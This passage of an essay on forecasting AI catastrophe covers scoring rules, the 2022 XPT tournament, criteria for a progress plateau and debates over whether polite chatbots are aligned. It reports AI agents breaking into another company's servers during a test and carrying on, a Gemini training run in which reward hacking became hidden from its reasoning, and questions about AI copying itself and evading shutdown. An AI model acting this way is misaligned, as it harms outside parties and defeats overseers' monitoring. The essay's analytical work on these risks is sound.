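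The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and more negative for worse ones.

| Forecast of invasion | Brier score after the invasion | Logarithmic score after the invasion | Brier score if Russia had not invaded | Logarithmic score if Russia had not invaded |
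|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 34% | 0.44 | −1.08 | 0.12 | −0.42 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.49 | −1.20 |

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty instead would worsen the expected score to 0.30. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

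A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 34% chance should happen about a third of the time. Judging a forecaster requires scores from many questions.

### Why nobody can score or collect on extinction

The question "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" has a deadline and a fairly clear resolution rule. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. If humanity does not survive, no one is left to compare scores. The forecaster who says 0% therefore scores better in every comparison anyone can make, whatever the true risk.

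Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem. A contract that pays $1 on human extinction is worthless to its owner, so its price would stay near zero even if traders thought extinction likely. Alexander (2026) argues more generally in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets can only predict observable events, because they have to pay the winners.

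Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect after winning, but the other bettor can partly solve this problem by paying in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky could spend before any catastrophe. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

These terms don't reveal Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk, because they could suit him at very different probabilities. Ignoring interest, the bet favours him if he puts the chance of doom above 50%, since he would then expect to repay less than $100. If he discounts future money by 2% a year, the break-even point falls to about 35%. At 5.5% a year it falls to zero, because the bet is then no worse than an ordinary loan. The bet still exposes him to a loss on a fixed date, which is more than most advocates have accepted.

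Forecasters can also ask about events short of extinction, or ask conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if testers found a certain dangerous capability by 2030. A forecaster's estimates for the cases where testers do and don't find it, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the forecaster's overall estimate. Anyone can check this immediately, so they can find inconsistent forecasts decades before the deadline.

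Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, acknowledge that this method worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but they doubt that it works for human extinction from AI. When there is little evidence to find, forecasters may do best by copying the last published median, and if they all make the same mistake, the method rewards them for it.

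### The tournament of 2022

The best-known attempt to forecast human extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. They made forecasts alone and then debated in groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

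The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a wider spread than the gap between the two medians. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

### What would change each side's mind

Alexander and other readers suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" specialists and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked together for eight weeks. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million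 years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 observations that might change people's minds by 2030, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table shows each group's median answers to six of these questions.

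| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk of catastrophe: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk of catastrophe: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
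| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

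These answers are good evidence against the strict unfalsifiability charge. The concerned group named observations that would substantially lower its estimate, and the sceptics named some that would raise theirs. If METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold, a likelihood ratio of about 10.

Answering even the best questions would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot, without contradiction, expect more than a 10% chance of an observation that would raise that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

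The two groups also differed in which observations would change their minds. A solution to alignment would reassure the concerned group but make no difference to the sceptics, who already thought the danger remote. Each group would be strongly influenced if the experts it trusted changed their minds, presumably because this would suggest that they had seen new evidence. But a forecasting question about experts' opinions leaves open what evidence would change the experts' minds.

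Some answers were inconsistent. The concerned group thought that two deadly events would lower the risk of catastrophe, perhaps because people would react to them. But when its members had spent only ten minutes on a similar question, they said the risk would rise to 37%. During the project, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, although the group had often said that new policies would affect its estimates very little. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast well this far ahead. Open Philanthropy, which is concerned about AI risk, funded the project and helped choose the concerned participants. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

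The events of 2026 show how much the answer to a forecasting question can depend on its wording. One question asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it displayed "power-seeking behavior". The concerned group gave this a 30% chance by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 5%. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible. Both groups could claim to have been right, because a judge would have to decide whether locking a model away disables it and whether breaking into another company's servers to solve a test problem counts as seeking power.

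The institute has since set up an expert panel called LEAP, which regularly forecasts AI progress. On average, its experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. If AI transforms research but writes mediocre novels, it is unclear how to score the forecast. The panel's questions about single benchmarks are much easier to settle.

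### Whether anyone can check forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late", but they still think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so a forecaster could justify a probability only by their record.

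Their thought experiment is meant to show that a forecaster's track record cannot help either. Forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows and states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates the probability of any rarer event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

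The numbers follow from how rarely F and G differ. G's floor, ε, is 0.01. A fraction ε of the events have probabilities below it, and on those F's average advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of order ε² or ε³. Luck gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1 per event, so the number of events needed grows as 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) under the Brier rule.

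However, nearly all of this luck comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, they give identical answers to every question above 1%, and their scores on those questions cancel exactly. Only the rare events matter. On these, under the logarithmic rule, F leads by an average of about ε/4 = 0.0025 per question, and the variance of the difference is also about 0.0025. To have a 95% chance of being ahead, F needs an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of rare-event questions is

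n = 1.645² / 0.0025 ≈ 1,080.

Since one question in a hundred is about an event this rare, the two would need about 108,000 questions in all to include 1,080 about such events. That is roughly a thousandth of the original figure. Under the Brier rule, they would need about 810 rare-event questions, or 81,000 in all. These figures are rough because only about five of the 1,080 events would happen, but the original conclusion that nobody could detect such overestimation is wrong.

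An organiser could also ask only about the rare events. A simpler check, which needs no rival forecaster, is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the estimates are probably too high, since correct estimates would give that result only 5% of the time. Much smaller probabilities are still impractical to check this way, because an estimate of one in a million would require about three million events.

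The recalculation shows that people's skill at forecasting rare events can be tested, but it doesn't provide a way to test their forecasts of human extinction from AI. If two forecasters differed as much as the tournament's medians, 3% and 0.38%, on about 110 independent questions and every answer was "no", the results would favour the lower figures by 20 to 1. But there is only one human species, and skill at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes might not carry over to forecasting its extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's statistical argument therefore fails, but their objection about the lack of similar cases still holds.

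They also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages inflated estimates, because forecasters fear the infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. This seems overstated. Someone torn between several estimates should report the average, as in the earlier example of three accounts of AI, and that average can be well above the middle estimate without being inflated.

A researcher who helped write the 2023 study, and was by then working at Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss whether the risk is "negligible", a word readers can interpret in very different ways. In the reply's example, one person puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had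 given the attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. The numbers make clear where the two disagree, which words like "unlikely" would not.

The first person's numbers contradict each other. If the chance of an attack is 1% and the risk of extinction after an attack is one in a thousand, the overall risk of extinction is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. This mistake supports using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk tiny.

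A single number can still hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends giving a range of probabilities based on what people know and what they cannot rule out. If one face of a die has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving that range is more honest than choosing a number within it. For human extinction from AI, though, the range might be so wide that it would hardly help anyone decide what to do.

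### How the forecasts have fared

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against events, and their most common error has been to underestimate it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

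Mathematics produced the biggest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86. As a member of LEAP, he also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

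Other forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the median forecast was 40% and AI scored 40.7%. So forecasters did not always underestimate AI, and their largest errors came in 2026.

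Some of the people most worried about AI wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which makes it a useful test. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might surpass human researchers, and included many numbers so that others could check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. AI systems had scored 74.5% on a test of fixing software faults, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. They calculated a pace for each prediction, where 50% would mean progress was half as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category would have given 75% or more, but they thought that method less informative. In July they revised the overall pace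 to about 75%.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster progress than the forecasters had expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an uncertain estimate by METR to conclude that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They admitted that the model had been wrong and looked for the reasons. Critics who say doom forecasters ignore evidence should give this group credit for publishing its errors.

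AI systems have become very good forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably as good as skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a Metaculus contest over the summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Such systems could answer a thousand questions about rare events cheaply, so the recalculated version of Narayanan and Kapoor's test is now practical for many subjects.

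Forecasters have been less successful at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that early in the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem this year. A year ago the institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions are the most relevant to catastrophe, but even a correct answer may not show what causes what. For example, a forecaster might raise their estimate of risk if strict AI laws passed because they would infer that governments had seen something alarming, not because they thought the laws were harmful. To test whether AI forecasters can tell cause from correlation, the institute uses a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

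### From capability forecasts to catastrophe forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who trusts any of the tournament's estimates should trust the superforecasters', since trained forecasters have usually beaten subject specialists. Todd's results weaken that advice for AI, where the specialists did better, but don't show that the specialists were also right about extinction.

In the 2023 study, the sceptics put the chance of AI surpassing people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. If such AI arrives, both groups will have been right, and the likelihood ratio between their views will be close to 1, so its arrival will barely help to decide between them. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%, so the sceptics earned the better score if the results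 of 2026 count as a "yes". Neither group had expected a success of that kind to change its estimate of catastrophe much.

The speed of progress is more informative. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% and 30% respectively. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and the sceptics relied partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The surprises of 2026 count against that assumption, but have much less bearing on the sceptics' other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the likelihood that people would respond to danger.

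A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much the experts' better record on forecasting capabilities might raise trust in their catastrophe estimate. Suppose someone starts with equal trust in the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, for an average of 1.69%, and sees a one-in-four chance that skill at forecasting capabilities reflects skill at forecasting catastrophe. If it does, the experts' better record has a probability of 0.8 when their catastrophe estimate is the better one and 0.2 when it isn't. If it doesn't, the record has a probability of 0.5 either way. Trust in the experts then rises from 50% to about 58%, and the combined estimate from 1.69% to about 1.89%.

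Advocates could gain more credibility by being right about dangerous behaviour, especially where sceptics had predicted the opposite. Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, and several are about such behaviour. For example, the concerned group thought it 25 times as likely as the sceptics did that METR would find by then that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown.

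## A plateau in AI progress as counter-evidence

If AI stopped improving, people would have good reason to worry less about what later systems might do. A scaling plateau is therefore one of the few observations that both sides could agree in advance would count against urgent preparation. They would also need to agree on how to recognise a plateau, because people can easily mistake a disappointing product for one.

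### How to recognise a plateau

Nobody can check for a lasting stall without numbers. A workable definition of a plateau would require all of the following over a period of two years:

- The best models improve at less than a quarter of their pace in the previous three years, both on a broad index of capability and in the length of the tasks they can complete.
- Developers at least quadruple the computing power they use for their largest training runs.
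- The models that companies keep for internal use stall as well.
- The tests still contain tasks that the best models fail.

For the broad index, people could use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For task length, they could use METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time.

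Two years is long enough for the difference to be obvious. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every sixteen months grows less than threefold. Over four months, the increases are 100% and 19%, and measurement error could hide much of the gap.

The definition uses growth rather than level because growth is easier to measure reliably. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times always changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change their growth rate.

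Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in time horizons can seem to slow down just because models have passed the 30-minute mark.

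The condition about computing power excludes slowdowns that have another cause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If investors became too cautious and this growth stopped, AI progress would probably slow, but the slowdown would not show whether more computing power would have produced dangerous AI. A crash in AI share prices would not count as a plateau either.

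Any test for a plateau has to include internal models, because companies do not release everything they build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise steady pace, but that with its internal models included, progress has clearly sped up. Outsiders could also mistake a company's caution about releases for a stall.

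### What would follow from one

A plateau in AI progress would most directly suggest that dangerous AI will arrive later, so work on safeguards could safely start later too. How much later is unclear, because nobody can tell at the start of a plateau how long it will last. Suppose a new training method ends the plateau, AI becomes dangerous two years after that, and safeguards take five years to build. Anyone who waited for progress to resume before starting work would finish three years after AI became dangerous.

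A plateau in AI progress makes the danger less likely if people use the extra time to make AI safer, or if the plateau shows that current methods cannot produce dangerous AI and nobody finds others. If dangerous AI is certain to come eventually, a delay by itself changes only the date. Suppose an advocate of early preparation thinks it 50% likely that current methods lead to dangerous AI, and a two-year plateau has a 10% chance of happening if they do and a 50% chance if they don't. After such a plateau, the advocate's estimate should fall to 0.05/0.30, or about 17%. Staying at 50% would mean ignoring strong evidence.

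A plateau in AI progress can weaken the case for early preparation without showing that it is unnecessary. Suppose that safeguards take five years to build and a government is choosing between starting now and starting in five years. Starting now makes a difference only if dangerous AI arrives after year five, when those safeguards would be ready, and before year ten, when the later ones would be. If a plateau cuts the chance of that from 40% to 10%, and the safeguards would prevent a loss of 100 units, the value of starting now falls from 40 units to 10. Starting now is then still worthwhile if it costs 5 units more than waiting. If it costs 20 units more, it was worthwhile before the plateau but no longer is.

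The stall also reduces the expected loss from waiting a year from 8 units to 2, if the chance is spread evenly over the five years. The government might reasonably spend that year finding out whether the stall will last.

Using the chance that dangerous AI arrives within the next five years in this calculation would be a mistake, because safeguards begun now would not be ready by then. It can even make the value of starting now appear to fall when it has risen. Suppose the plateau cuts the chance of arrival in the next five years from 40% to 10%, but raises the chance for the five years after that from 20% to 30%. The value of starting now then rises from 20 units to 30, because the delay gives people time to finish safeguards that would otherwise have come too late.

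Sceptics can reply that early work is worth little while nobody knows how dangerous AI would be built, and that the same money will achieve much more later. A plateau would strengthen this reply by making it more likely that dangerous AI will depend on methods nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to postpone safeguards designed around one kind of model, but a much weaker reason to postpone general ones, such as training inspectors or securing companies' computers against theft.

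### The GPT-5 episode

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman boasted that it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. Technical bugs spoiled the launch, and OpenAI cut off access to all its older models but soon reversed the decision. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, says that many people found the new model worse in daily use, perhaps unfairly, despite its state-of-the-art benchmark scores.

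Some officials in Washington treated the disappointment as a refutation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

But AI progress had not stalled. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That is a doubling time of between six and seven months, close to the long-run average. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave a faster doubling time of about 135 days from January to August 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

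The results counted against the most aggressive forecasts. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. A commenter noted that GPT-5 could complete only 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while a curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. Krishnan therefore had some evidence against AGI within a year or two, but nothing close to proof. If a release like GPT-5 had a 60% chance of happening if AGI was at most five years away, and an 80% chance otherwise, someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should have lowered that to about 43%.

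MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most said they expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had expected a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous.

This was mostly a legitimate update. The interviewees changed their predicted dates for AGI a little in response to weak evidence about timing. They kept their view of how dangerous AGI would be, about which GPT-5's reception gave them almost no evidence. However, the magazine had sought out the movement's biggest names, so its sample would probably have missed anyone who had left because of GPT-5.

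Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a less satisfactory answer, that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is true of the claim that safeguards will be needed some day, but anyone who wants work on them to start now is relying on an estimate of when they will be needed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, did give a time frame, saying that many people should be working on the problem if AGI is possible at any time in the next 30 years. This standard is reasonable for research, which is cheap, but it would be too easy to meet for expensive restrictions, because even after a long plateau few people could be confident that AGI was more than 30 years away.

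Forecasters who moved their dates in only one direction would deserve suspicion. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved theirs earlier in April 2026, they added the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had continued the fast trend.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

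AI progress has not plateaued on the main measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

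Two days later METR published new measurements, which included longer and more open-ended tasks than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, a score that Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

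Progress inside Anthropic may be faster still. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz highlights METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, signs one would expect before a plateau. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to several interpretations. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human research teams before 2029. After the assessment, Lifland and colleagues all expected this in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

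The best current argument for slower progress is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026). It compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Benchmarks suggest that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the real task lengths would be about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

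Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of researchers' requests are impossible for anyone, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, the gap between benchmarks and office work is probably real, and it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a job. But the gap is not a plateau, since the same OpenAI data include the rise from 23% to 46%.

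### Curves that have to flatten

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, so sceptics are right that AI's growth curves must flatten somewhere. OpenAI's 46% can double only once before the next doubling would exceed 100%. Spending has limits too. If the computing capacity added each quarter kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would be more than 9,000 times as large in ten years. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect training compute and human labour to grow more slowly, which would slow AI progress unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

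The usual reply is that nothing about a curve's early shape fixes where it will flatten. In a common model of growth towards a ceiling, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

r × (1 − x/K),

where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the rate when the ceiling is far away. Suppose that capability doubles every four months when far from the ceiling. When it has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is still only about 4.4 months, a change that would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Capability would then reach half the ceiling in about 13 months, and by that time the slowdown would be obvious.

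A ceiling on AI progress could be close without anyone having noticed, or it could be extremely far away. To conclude that AI will stay safe, a sceptic has to show that the ceiling lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and the fact that every curve flattens doesn't show this.

### What advocates should accept in advance

A plateau should relax the measures that depend on AI's rapid progress and leave those that would be worthwhile anyway. Advocates could commit themselves to something like this:

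| Observation | Relax | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year plateau, as defined above | Emergency pauses and deadlines based on dangerous AI arriving within a few years | Safety research, monitoring and incident reporting |
| Independent testers with full access find that ten times the computing power barely improves a company's internal models | Limits on the size of training runs | Checks on new training methods |
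| Models keep improving at tasks with checkable answers but stall for two years at tasks that need judgement | Measures aimed at AI that directs its own research | Protection against hacking by AI |
| A five-year plateau that several new training methods fail to end | Most rules written for more capable future systems | A small research programme and regular measurement |

The commitment should also include a condition for reinstating the measures, such as the time horizon doubling twice within a year. Otherwise, advocates would have reason to resist relaxing any measure, for fear of never getting it back.

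Nobody prominent seems to have promised to withdraw a policy recommendation if AI progress stalls. Valentine's proposal to reconsider in 2028 comes closest, but it concerns how much attention people give to doom, not which rules they support. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they intend to update their forecasts regularly as evidence comes in. This commits them to publishing later dates if progress stalls, but not to withdrawing any policy they have recommended. They could add such a promise to their next update, since they already track the doubling times it would need.

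## Easy alignment as counter-evidence

If AI turned out to be easy to align, people would have good reason to worry less, even if it kept improving. Today's chatbots mostly do what users ask. Critics complain that advocates of early preparation refuse to count this as evidence of safety, because they treat misbehaviour as proof of danger but say that an AI that behaves well may be pretending.

### The argument from everyday behaviour

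Barnett and his fellow Mechanize founders note that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never appeared in the training data, and that people keep giving AIs new tools and abilities. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that AIs plot to kill everyone, yet even with this many observations, people "rarely, if ever" catch one doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that language models are "noisy sources of evidence" because developers trained them to sound friendly. They add that many goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of those goals would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

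The Mechanize founders reply that most of the possible goals someone could have in sharing cookies are not generous either, but nobody concludes that a coworker who brings some to the office is a poisoner. This is a good answer to the part about counting goals, because the number of goals that fit a behaviour does not determine how probable each one is. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, likens such counting to the creationist argument that nobody could find a working protein because so many possible proteins don't work. Neither evolution nor AI developers pick at random from all the possibilities.

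The point about training doesn't depend on the counting argument. Developers adjust a model until it is polite, whereas nobody adjusts a coworker's brain until the coworker brings cookies. A model that is kind can earn the same score in training as one that acts kindly for the sake of the score.

Barnett and colleagues have more confidence in training because it adjusts every connection in the network directly, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. They compare training to upbringing, since a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably come to condemn it too. "You do get what you train for," they write. But developers train for a score, and training produces cheating when cheating earns a high score, as happened with OpenAI's boat-racing program. Similarly, medieval merchants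 who grew up with the ban on interest found ways to disguise it.

Google has some direct evidence of the effects of training that rewards the appearance of good behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the full report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

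If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that training can spoil a signal, although this model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end.

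### Theories refitted afterwards

The Mechanize founders also complain that, whatever the evidence, the theory always turns out to have fitted it. Gyges names two developments that should have changed advocates' minds. Early writing about AI danger often imagined an AI in somebody's basement that suddenly improved itself, but modern AI needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, so there are perhaps five companies to worry about. People can also now convey their meaning and preferences to a computer, which Gyges says was impossible ten years ago.

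Advocates should concede that the basement scenario is much less likely than it seemed, as is a disaster caused by a machine taking a request too literally. But an AI can understand what people want without sharing their goals. During the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and carried on.

People who think AI is under control can also adjust their theories to fit new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress that a misconfigured test explained its models' break-ins better than misaligned goals did. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. The company later retreated from its explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

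### What good behaviour is worth

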